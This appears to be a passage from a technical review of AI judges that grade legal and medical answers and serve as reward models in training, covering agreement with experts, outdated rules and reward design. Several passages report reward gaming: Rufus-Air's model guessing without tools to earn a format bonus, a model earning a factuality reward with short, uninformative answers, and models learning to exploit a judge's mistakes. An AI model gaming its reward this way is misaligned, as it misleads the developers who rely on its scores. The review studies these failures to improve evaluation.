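The gains from the warning may also be overstated. In every pair, only the wrong answer had scholarly references, so a judge that distrusted all references would get a perfect score. In real grading, such a judge would penalize a correct answer for citing the statute. A better test would give the right answer genuine citations in half of the pairs, give the wrong answer invented ones in the other half, and let the judge look them up.

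## Applying the right text, and where human graders are still needed

A judge with the right version of Section 574b can determine that the tenant's email was a valid form of objection. But the section doesn't settle whether she can stay in the flat, because that depends on whether her hardship outweighs the landlord's interest in ending the lease, and two competent lawyers could weigh the same facts differently.

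### What the text settles and what it leaves open

Once a judge has the right version of a rule, grading a rate, a deadline or a dose limit usually means comparing two values. But a rule with a fixed number can set different limits for different cases. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from South Korean fire-safety law. A floor counts as "windowless", and may need equipment such as sprinklers, if its openings add up to no more than 1/30 of its floor area. For a floor of 1,015 square meters, the limit is about 34 square meters.

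Someone asked the National Fire Agency whether the floor area of such a building includes an open-air corridor along one side. The fire-safety decree uses a building decree's definition of floor area, which measures to the centerlines of walls, columns "or other similar partitions". The agency replied that this definition applies even if the corridor is open, so the measurement doesn't stop at the inner wall.

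A judge with both decrees could easily work out 1/30 of an area. It would still have to decide whether the open edge of a corridor has a "similar partition", and before the agency replied, it might have found no authority on the point. There is often a period before any court or agency interprets a new provision. During that time, a judge would be enforcing a rule that nobody has made if it failed every reading except its own.

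In medicine, grading is often difficult because several current rules apply to the same patient. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) used a logic program to look for conflicts in guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, which are diabetes drugs that also protect the kidneys. The program found only 37 pairs of recommendations that directly contradicted each other, but 2,442 pairs that conflicted in patients with more than one condition. For example, a patient with kidney disease and low blood pressure may need the drug for long-term protection but be at risk from it now. Even if the judge looks up both guidelines correctly, that doesn't settle which concern comes first.

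Guideline bodies also disagree with each other. *ARCagent* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome). The British body NICE rules out graded exercise therapy, in which patients gradually increase their activity, while the German institute IQWiG takes the opposite position. A judge that retrieved only one of these guidelines would fail an answer based on the other. ARCagent keeps a list of known conflicts and presents both positions when a question concerns one of them. A judge could use a similar list, but it would miss conflicts that nobody had noticed.

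A conversion factor can have two defensible values. Ye and colleagues point out that US federal guidance from 2016 multiplied methadone doses above 60 mg a day by 12 to get the morphine equivalent. The 2022 guidance uses 4.7. A daily dose of 70 mg therefore converts to either 840 mg or 329 mg of morphine. Some state guidelines still seem to follow the older schedule, so a judge that checks only the latest federal guidance could fail a doctor's answer that follows the state's current advice.

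### How often judges agree with experts

The share of grades on which a judge and an expert agree can be misleading, because a judge that passes everything will agree with the expert 90% of the time if 90% of answers are correct. Cohen's kappa, which the tests of SAGE also used, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the two graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each passes an answer.

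In the fire-safety study, Chae and colleagues had GPT-4o grade its own answers against the agency's official replies, and two of the researchers graded the same answers.

| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge and the humans agreed on 88.3% of the answers. The judge passed 62.1% and the humans passed 72.0%, so they would have agreed on about 55% by chance. That gives a kappa of about 0.74.

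More than nine in ten of the judge's errors were correct answers marked wrong. It failed 15% of the answers that the humans accepted but passed only 3% of those they rejected, so its grades would put the model's accuracy at 62% instead of 72%. According to Chae and colleagues, the judge mostly failed correct answers when the official reply was short and the model's answer gave more detail. The judge didn't have the statutes, so it couldn't check the extra detail. Retrieval might well reduce this kind of error.

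In the German study, a legal expert scored 192 answers on the same criteria as the judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Prior and colleagues report a kappa between the two of 0.860 for whether the legal conclusion was right, but only 0.549 for whether the answer identified the right provisions. If chance agreement were 50%, those figures would correspond to agreement on 93% and 77% of answers. A conclusion is often yes or no, whereas experts can differ on which provisions an answer needs to cite. Because the study used only one expert, it can't show whether a second lawyer would have agreed with the first more often than the judge did.

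Agreement also depended on how the graded model produced its answer. Kappa was 0.73 to 0.81 for answers written with date-filtered retrieval and 0.59 to 0.64 for answers written from memory or with web search. The judge was therefore less reliable on the answers most likely to use the wrong version.

#### Newer judges

GPT-4o, from 2024, is now several generations old, and Gemini 3 Flash also has newer successors. Four more studies compared AI judges with human experts, most of them using newer judges. In law, *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compared three judges with three attorneys on 341 rubric items, and *LexRubric* (2026) compared one judge with three Chinese legal experts. In medicine, *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) used a panel of ten physicians, and *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*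 (2026) checked an automated grader against three physicians on 1,296 judgments.

| Test | Judge | Judge's kappa | Individual expert's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Legal Research Bench* | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 | 0.71 to 0.73 | 0.64 |
| *LexRubric* | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.59 | Not reported |
| *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters* | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| *An evidence-traceable benchmark* | Purpose-built grading agent | 0.86 | 0.81 |

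In three of the four tests, the best judge did about as well as an individual expert or better. But in *SoK*, a survey of how people and machines grade legal answers, Nagl (2026) warns that such comparisons rarely use the same standard for both. Studies often compare each expert with a single colleague but compare the judge with the majority or average of several experts, which is a steadier standard.

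The averages also hide large differences between tasks. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) found that no single model agreed with physicians as well as they agreed with each other on all five of its tasks. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini agreed with the physicians 68% of the time, while Claude and GPT-5 did so only 28% to 30% of the time. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which even the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria. It recommends validating a judge separately on each criterion. Doing so would also have revealed the weak score for legal basis in the German study.

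An AI judge's measured agreement with humans also depends on which human standard is used. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median agreement of 83% across 13 studies. In one of them, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%.

Physicians also agree less about how to apply evidence than about which evidence is relevant. In the evidence-traceable benchmark, their kappas were 0.64 to 0.81 for matching evidence and 0.48 to 0.69 for applying it. The automated grader scored higher on both, but the reference labels were ambiguous, which better retrieval would not fix, so the paper cautions against treating the higher scores as an advantage.

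### When judges agree and examiners don't

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* shows how AI judges grade Thai bar exam answers when the grading rules have a gap. Three examiners and 26 AI judges graded the same 15 answers, and all of them largely agreed on the ten for which the grading regulation was clear.

The other five answered a question about when a company is bound by its director's acts. Some candidates reached the right conclusion but cited only the general rule, Section 1023 of the Civil and Commercial Code, and not the good-faith exception in Section 1023/1 that decided the case. The regulation doesn't specify how many marks such an answer deserves. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

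Of the 26 judges, 22 scored in or near the majority's range, and none consistently scored in the third examiner's range. The three judges that the researchers studied more closely agreed with each other far more than the examiners did, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure like kappa for more than two graders) of 0.77, compared with 0.36 for the examiners.

This sample shows that a panel of AI judges can agree on a question that experts dispute. A developer who asks for human review only when the judges disagree would have missed most of this dispute. The sample is small, and the minority view belongs to one strict examiner, so it doesn't prove that AI judges always side with the majority.

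### The Polish appeal-board exam

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest gap between a judge and human graders. Three models, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik, took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The exam has a multiple-choice test and a written judgment. All three models are now old.

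Retrieval helped with the multiple-choice questions. On past exams, GPT-4.1 scored 77.9% without retrieval and 88.4% when it could search statutes, commentary and decisions, but the researchers had used those exams to choose their method. On the real 2025 exam, the same system scored 74%, two points more than without retrieval. A simpler search that included the answer options in its query reached 84%, but the team tried it only after the exam.

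The examining committee failed all three written judgments. GPT-4o then graded them using the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| Model | Committee, total out of 100 | AI judge, total out of 100 | Committee, legal provisions out of 30 | AI judge, legal provisions out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

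The committee found citations to provisions that didn't exist, real provisions applied to the wrong point, and reasoning that contradicted itself. All three judgments also got the composition of the adjudicating panel wrong. The AI judge missed most of these errors and rated Bielik's fragmentary draft almost the same as the two better ones. Its marks for language were much closer to the committee's, at least for GPT-4.1 and Claude, so fluent legal prose may have hidden the errors.

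A test of three documents with one outdated judge can't establish how current judges would do. The committee also knew that AI had written the judgments. The judge couldn't look up the cited articles. A lookup would have exposed an invented article, but the judge would still have had to notice that a real one didn't fit the facts. The judge's instructions also didn't include the committee's rule that a single cardinal error means failure. Nagl points out that nobody has tested whether stating such a rule would have helped.

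The models did much better on formal requirements. Karp and colleagues had them extract facts such as filing dates and fees from 101 cases, and a program then calculated the deadline for the appeal. GPT-4.1's average accuracy was about 98%. Such checks have one right answer, which a person can verify quickly.

### Fixed checks or an AI judge?

Cymbler and colleagues reject AI judges for questions about old law. They argue that a judge shares the bias it is supposed to detect, because it may accept an out-of-date or too recent figure that matches its own memory. Their program looks for required items in the answer instead:

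score = required items found in the answer / required items

For the French corporate tax rate in 2018, the items are the article number, 219, and the value, 33⅓%, with a small tolerance for rounding. Anyone who disputes a grade can compare the value with the official text. The 2018 value will never go out of date, though a question about "the current rate" would need updating.

However, the method grades very little of an answer. Since most of the French questions named the article, the check usually tested a single figure. It can't assess reasoning, and it can give the wrong grade. For example, a response that cites Article 219 but wrongly claims that 25% had replaced 33⅓% by 2018 would pass because it contains both required items.

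Prior and colleagues needed a judge to grade legal reasoning, and they gave it a reference answer based on the right version of the law. Cymbler and colleagues object that this judge still inherits the bias. The objection is partly right, because older judges such as GPT-4o sometimes rejected a reference answer that contradicted their memory, but newer ones mostly follow it.

In the German validation, kappa was 0.82 on questions about recent amendments and 0.70 on questions that depend on an older version of the law. This gap would appear if the judge leaned towards current law, but also if questions about older versions were harder to grade, so the validation doesn't settle the dispute. To find out, the researchers would have to count how many of the judge's errors favored the newer rule.

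The two methods suit different parts of an answer, and neither replaces an expert:

| Method | Can grade | Cannot grade |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed check | An exact rate, date, dose or article number | Reasoning, or whether the answer endorses the figure it contains |
| Judge with a reference answer | Whether a free-text answer reaches the same result for similar reasons | Rule changes since someone wrote the reference; reliably, sound answers that take another route |
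| Judge with retrieved text | Whether an answer fits the version in force, including details missing from the reference | Which of several defensible readings is right |
| Human expert | Scope, competing interests, new provisions and conflicts between authorities | Large numbers of answers at low cost |

Experts are also an imperfect standard, because their grades vary. Nagl cites a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 people graded each script without a marking scheme. On average, the highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.5 points apart on an 18-point scale. A contested answer therefore needs more than one expert grader.

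### Who should grade what

Before any grading, an expert should mark which parts of each question the law or guideline settles, because AI judges are not good enough at identifying them. Chae and colleagues gave models a fire-safety provision but withheld the second document needed to answer the question. GPT-4o correctly identified the question as unanswerable 72% of the time, and the four other models did so only 43% to 54% of the time. Some may have recalled the missing rule from training, but they were instructed to use only the supplied text. The judges in the German clinical study also rarely declined to give a grade.

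A program can then check the settled values, including whether the cited version applied on the relevant date. If a question asks only for a tax rate and the answer gives the wrong one, the answer needs no further grading. The program should pass an answer to the grounded judge if the grade also depends on reasoning, or if the figure doesn't match but the question allows more than one, as with methadone.

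The grounded judge should work from a rubric that an expert has written for that question and checked against the version of the rules in force. Nagl considers a task-specific rubric the strongest way to improve agreement with human graders. Giving GPT-5 the model solution and marking scheme raised its agreement with human graders, measured by weighted kappa, from 0.58 to 0.91 on German public-law exams and from 0.31 to 0.60 on criminal-law exams. The same material lowered GPT-5.1's agreement, so a developer has to test the rubric with the judge that will use it.

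The rubric also has to allow for sound answers that its author didn't expect. German examination law forbids examiners from marking a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong. Zubaer and colleagues instruct their three judges to credit departures from the model solution only if they are legally sound. But Nagl found no study that had tested whether automatic graders of legal answers give such credit reliably.

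Human experts should grade the parts marked as open, such as whether a tenant's hardship is serious enough. The judge should also send the experts any answer that takes an unexpected approach, contradicts itself or scores close to the pass mark. Nagl recommends doing this no matter how confident the judge is.

These triggers would not catch every bad grade. The Polish judge's scores of 85 to 90 were far above the pass mark of 50, so experts should also regrade a random sample of the answers the judge passed. They should do this without seeing its grades, because people are drawn towards a grade they have already seen.

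Human graders could still have a lot of work. In a calculus exam that Nagl cites, people had to grade about 70% of the items for the combined system to reach human accuracy. The share in law or medicine could be higher or lower, depending mainly on how many questions have a settled answer. Where experts still disagree after discussion, the developer should record the range of grades the experts consider acceptable. Nagl cites research in which judges chosen for their agreement with a single forced label performed up to 31% worse.

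## Using a judge that looks things up to train a model

Training a model can take hundreds of thousands of grades, far more than experts could give by hand, so an AI judge has to give nearly all of them.

### How grades become reward

One common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The graded model answers the same question several times, the judge grades every answer, and a program compares each reward with the group's average:

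advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model usually limits the change.

Suppose a model answers the tenancy question eight times. Twice it says the email was enough, and six times it says the objection needed a signature. A judge with the current Section 574b passes the two correct answers and fails the six outdated ones. If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each outdated answer gets −0.58. A judge with the old rule reverses the grades, so the correct answers get −1.73 and the outdated ones get +0.58. If the judge passes all eight, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

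Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers. A judge picks the better answer in each pair, and training makes the model favor it. Developers usually collect the pairs before training, so they reflect whatever rule the judge applied when it compared the answers.

### Reward models that learned to use tools

*Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) describes Themis, an early reward model that uses tools. Themis first writes down whether a tool would help, then calls the tool and reads the result. It can repeat these steps before it writes a rationale and scores the answer. Its seven tools included a calculator, a translator and Google search. It learned in training to score the better of two answers higher and to write its own tool calls and reasoning.

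Themis picked the better answer 93.3% of the time, compared with 75.6% for the same base model without tools. The largest gain was in translation, where accuracy rose from 34% to 91%. On the questions that needed Google search, accuracy fell from 72% to 65%, although a version trained only on those questions improved from 65% to 76%. Themis is therefore better evidence for using tools in general than for looking up rules. People also compared models trained with Themis to models trained with ordinary reward models. The Themis-trained models won 32% of the comparisons on average, which is an improvement only if they lost less than 32%.

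#### OpenReward

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained *OPENREWARD*, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, to search before choosing between two long answers. At each step, the model either stops or searches one of three collections (Wikipedia, scientific papers or PubMed). Each result goes into its prompt and guides the next step. When it stops, it names the better answer and gives a short explanation.

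To get training examples, the researchers had a language model write a question from a document and answer it twice, once with the document and once without. They labelled the answer written with the document as better, which gave them more than 27,000 pairs without human labelling. They then trained OpenReward with GRPO, using this reward:

reward = V + 0.5 × V × T

V is 1 if OpenReward picks the labelled answer and 0 otherwise, and T is the credit for choosing suitable tools. Because V multiplies T, searching earns nothing when the verdict is wrong. When the researchers rewarded only the verdict, the model stopped searching and judged directly. When they rewarded tool use even after a wrong verdict, it searched far too much.

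The table shows average accuracy on 2,000 test pairs, where guessing would score 50%. RM-R1 is a reward model of the same size that reasons in writing but can't search.

| Judge | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 58.3% | 63.2% |
| RM-R1 | 54.2% | – |
| RM-R1, trained further on the same pairs | 68.0% | – |
| OpenReward | – | 91.3% |

The fairest comparison for OpenReward is with the version of RM-R1 trained on the same pairs, and it suggests that search added up to 23 points. But the test pairs were made the same way as the training pairs, so the "better" answer was always the one written from a document, and OpenReward could search the same kinds of documents. On two outside benchmarks, OpenReward averaged 78.5%, and RRM-7B, a reward model without search, averaged 78.1%.

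Training with OpenReward improved models only slightly. Hu and colleagues used it to choose DPO pairs for a 7-billion-parameter model, and the model's average on three tests rose from 45.9% to 48.0%. Pairs chosen by RM-R1 raised it to 47.1%, so search added about one percentage point. OpenReward's pairs brought no improvement on TriviaQA, the test most directly about facts.

OpenReward uses a copy of Wikipedia from 2018. If a fact has changed since then, OpenReward would reward the outdated answer and could cite a source for it.

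### What the judge reads in more recent training

Several training recipes from 2026 teach a model to search the web but grade its answers against stored ones. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an exact match with the reference answer earns the full reward, and a judge decides whether other answers are equivalent. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) also rewards a team of AI agents based on a judge's comparison of their final answer with a reference. A second judge grades the individual agents' reports using the evidence they collected, without browsing for more.

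This arrangement works badly when the reference answer predates a rule change. A model that searches well will find the text-form rule and get no reward, while a model that repeats the signature rule from memory will get the full reward. Beam's judge also rejects hedged answers, so it could penalize a model for explaining that the rule changed in 2025. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the judge can check an answer against evidence stored with each factual criterion, but that evidence goes out of date just as a reference answer does.

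The judge can also read the pages that the graded model found. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, trained a small reward model to do this. It checks, in order, whether the main claim cites a relevant page, whether a second page supports it, whether the two pages are independent, and whether the answer identifies conflicts between pages. It then checks how the answer handles agreement or conflict, including whether it weighs the sources' authority and age. An answer's score, from 1 to 7, depends on how far it gets through these checks.

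The independence check would help with old rules, because many web pages copy one another. In a sample of 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant, a third cited several pages that all went back to one source. Training with this reward raised the average score on 512 questions from 2.83 to 4.19, as graded by Gemini 3.1 Pro, a different judge. But the reward measures how well an answer uses its pages, not whether the answer is true. If the graded model retrieves only old pages about Section 574b, a careful answer based on them will score well.

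#### Rewards that check claims against retrieved pages

Two designs come closer to a judge that looks things up. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses both as baselines for training models to write accurate long answers. One splits an answer into separate claims, checks each against retrieved evidence using a method called VeriScore, and rewards the answer according to the results. The other, from Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, is all or nothing:

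reward = 1 if the judge finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved pages, and 0 otherwise

Before training, Chen and colleagues searched Google once for each question and saved up to ten pages. During training, a program selected the passages most relevant to each new answer, and the judge, Qwen3-32B, compared them with the whole answer in a single step. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval is a test of general helpfulness graded by an AI judge.

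| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

In biographies, the all-or-nothing reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Much of the improvement in short answers came from the model saying "I don't know", which also earns a reward of 1. When the penalty for drifting from the original model was too weak, the model learned to earn the reward with short, uninformative answers.

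When a rule has changed, this reward depends heavily on which pages the search saved. If they contain only the current rule, the reward works as intended. If they contain both versions, the judge can find a contradiction in either answer, and "I don't know" will earn more than the right rule. Chen and colleagues also used the response stored in their dataset to search. If that response states the signature rule, the search will tend to find pages that agree with it.

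Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, give a reason to doubt published gains of this kind. They reran five training methods, including the VeriScore reward, on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. None clearly beat the untrained model. The VeriScore reward also gave credit for true claims that didn't address the question, and 36% of the biographies from the model trained with it contained such claims. The test doesn't disprove the original results, because the VeriScore run lasted only a tenth as long as the published one, and the test didn't include the all-or-nothing reward.

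When Amatya and colleagues checked claims in the longer biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about twenty points and the ranking of the training methods changed. The choice of evidence source affected the scores more than the choice of training method did.

### The cost per graded answer

*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares how many searches several systems make when checking long answers. Five earlier systems made between 16 and 107 searches per answer, mostly because they searched separately for related claims. EAVer groups related claims and reuses the results, and needed about three searches per answer.

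Suppose a training run uses 10,000 questions with eight answers each. Grading all 80,000 answers would take about 250,000 searches with EAVer and 8.6 million with the system that searches the most. Saving pages in advance, as Chen and colleagues did, would take one search per question, or 10,000. At SAGE's price of 0.43 cents per answer, grading the whole run would cost about $340. Grading from pages the graded model has already found needs no further search, and the reward model from Zhao and colleagues writes about 2,100 tokens (pieces of words) per judgment.

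EAVer saves searches by not looking up claims it is confident about. This doesn't suit changing rules, because a judge can be very confident about a rule that stood for decades before it changed. EAVer also accepted 36% to 42% of the unsupported claims in two tests, so it isn't yet safe to use as a reward, despite its low cost.

### What judging errors teach

The judge's error rates show which answers the reward favors. Let c be the catch rate on outdated answers and f the false-alarm rate on correct ones. If a passed answer earns 1 and a flagged one earns 0, then on average:

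reward of a correct answer = 1 − f

reward of an outdated answer = 1 − c

difference = (1 − f) − (1 − c) = c − f

A positive difference favors the correct answer over the outdated one. The next table applies the formula to rates from Shah and colleagues. This is only an illustration, because their experiment didn't train a model.

| Judge and evidence | Correct answer used for f | c | f | Difference |
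|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, complete record | Cites the current document | 48/48 | 0/48 | 1.00 |
| Gemini, replacement missing from the record | Cites the current document | 1/24 | 0/48 | 0.04 |
| The same, with a warning about gaps | Cites the current document | 22/24 | 0/48 | 0.92 |
| The same without a warning, counting every objection | Cites the current document | 1/24 | 19/48 | −0.35 |
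| Qwen 2.5 32B, texts alone | Cites the current document | 42/48 | 23/48 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, texts alone | Cites the old document, at an earlier date | 42/48 | 43/48 | −0.02 |

The 0.04 is an average of one catch and 23 passes. In GRPO, a group in which every answer passes produces no advantage, so the reward wouldn't teach the old rule in those 23 cases. It would leave the model's habits unchanged, and a model that learned mostly from older pages would often keep citing the old rule. If the total reward also includes another term, such as a preference for answers with more citations, that term will determine what the model learns in those cases.

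GRPO can also magnify a rare mistake. Suppose a gap in the record makes the judge pass seven answers, some of them outdated, and a random error makes it flag the eighth, which is correct. That answer gets an advantage of −2.65, and the others get +0.38. More samples would average out random errors, but they can't correct for the gap, because it affects every answer to the question in the same way.

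The fourth row shows why a developer should withhold the reward only for specified reasons, such as relying on a replaced rule. Gemini's 19 objections to current citations had nothing to do with outdated documents. If a model lost the reward for any objection, the outdated citation would earn more than the current one wherever the record had a gap.

Qwen flagged nearly every old citation regardless of date, which produces the slightly negative figure in the last row. That row compares answers to questions with different dates, but GRPO compares answers to the same question. For a question about current rules, Qwen's grades would still favor the current document by 0.40. For a question about an earlier year, Qwen would flag the correct old citation about 90% of the time. If Qwen passed some other answer more often, the model being trained would learn to avoid older law even where it applies.

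### When the rules change during training

Updating the document collection can change the reward for an identical answer. If an undated question asks whether a tenant may object by email, "no" earns 1 in December 2024 and 0 in January 2025. Adding a date to the question removes most of this problem, because an answer about an email sent on 20 November 2024 stays right or wrong whatever the Bundestag does later. The reward for that answer should change only when someone corrects a mistake in the collection.

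Stored grades cause a more lasting problem. Suppose a DPO dataset contains many pairs about the email question without a date, and a judge graded 60% of them before the amendment. The data will then favor the old rule by 60 to 40, even though every grade was right when the judge gave it. With GRPO, the judge grades new answers during training, but this helps only if it looks up current pages instead of using pages saved in advance.

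The graded model and the judge may also search the same index. If that index lacks an amendment, the model will give the old rule and the judge will confirm it. Suppose the shared index lacks the current rule for 10% of questions. The judge can't correct the model on any of them. If the model and the judge used separate indexes, each with gaps of that size but unrelated to the other's, both would lack the rule for only 1% of questions. Real indexes would have more gaps in common, because most are slow to add the newest amendments.

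Even if the judge grades perfectly, the model learns the rule in force during training and will keep repeating it after the rule is amended. A developer can retrain the model after every change or teach it to look rules up.

#### Rewarding lookup

Sometimes a reward for correct answers is enough to make a model search. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to use a search tool, and raised its average share of exactly correct answers from 9% to between 27% and 31%. But OpenReward stopped searching when it was rewarded only for its verdict. One likely reason is that a guess between two answers is right half the time, while a guess at an open question is rarely right. Many legal questions also have only two possible answers, yes or no, so training on them probably requires an explicit reward for searching.

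Recent recipes attach conditions to such a reward. *SIGHT* (2026) adds 0.1 for searching, but only if the answer is at least partly right. *Rufus-Air* (2026) gives no positive reward unless the model has made at least two successful tool calls. Its developers earlier gave a bonus for putting the final answer in a box, but dropped it after the model learned to earn it by guessing without tools.

These rewards check only that a search took place, so two successful searches for an outdated page would count. A developer could require the model to retrieve the version in force on the relevant date, which a program can check using the version's identifier. To test whether the model had learned to look rules up, the developer could replace a rule in the collection it searches after training and see whether its answers changed, which none of these studies did.

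#### Snapshots and regrading

A dated snapshot is a fixed copy of the document collection. If every grade records the snapshot and provisions the judge used, a developer can tell which rewards are comparable and which an amendment has made outdated. The saved pages that Chen and colleagues used were a kind of snapshot. They kept the evidence stable during training, but the researchers saved them for speed and didn't test what happens when they age.

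After an amendment, a developer can regrade only the answers whose grades relied on the changed provision. If those were 2% of a million stored grades, regrading them at SAGE's price would cost about $86, compared with $4,300 for all of them. This approach would miss grades that the judge gave from memory without recording a provision, so the judge should always name the rule it applied. After the regrading, the graded model would need further training on the new grades.

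No experiment directly tests regrading after a legal change. The nearest evidence is the medical calculation experiment by Ye and colleagues, where training on corrected labels raised scores by about 14 points, although few of the label errors came from changed rules.

If a judge's search fails, a developer can leave the answer out of the training step instead of recording a fail. Similarly, *OpenFC* (2026) trains a fact-checking model without penalizing it for reasonable tool calls made when the search service was down.

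### Does training on a judge make it a worse evaluator?

In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz (2026) argues that a judge becomes less reliable as an evaluator when developers also use it to build systems, for example to rank search results, filter training data or produce training labels. Researchers normally validate a judge by comparing its grades with human ones on existing systems, and assume the agreement will hold for future systems. But those systems may have been built to satisfy that judge or a similar one, so a high score partly reflects their access to the judge's preferences. Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results of one search engine, because that engine would then get a perfect score.

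Dietz doesn't dispute that judges improve systems, and in earlier studies people also found search results better after a judge reordered them. The worry is that in later comparisons the judge's score keeps rising but no longer shows whether quality has risen too. Dietz's short position paper has no experiment of its own, but the work on rewards gives it some support. When Amatya and colleagues scored every model's answers with every method's reward, the scores conflicted with one another and with the benchmarks. The improvement that Zhao and colleagues measured is also partly circular, because Gemini graded the answers with the same checklist that was used for the reward.

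Looking up rules should reduce this circularity but not remove it. If the graded model and the judge both consult the correct Section 574b, they should agree, and that agreement isn't suspicious. But the model can still learn during training to exploit the judge's mistakes, such as accepting any answer that quotes a statute. Using a different judge and a different index for the final evaluation would help, but Dietz warns that developers can build such safeguards into their systems too.

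People can detect the problem, as Dietz also argues, by grading new answers from current systems in every development cycle. The grades have to be fresh because old ones may end up in training data. A developer could have experts grade 200 answers before training and 200 after it, without showing them the judge's verdicts. If the judge's pass rate rose from 70% to 90% and the experts' stayed at 70%, the model would have learned to score better with the judge without improving by the experts' standards. With 200 answers, the margin of error on the experts' rate is about six points, so a smaller divergence could go unnoticed. The sample should include many answers about recently amended rules, and the experts should check those rules in official texts instead of the collection the judge searched.
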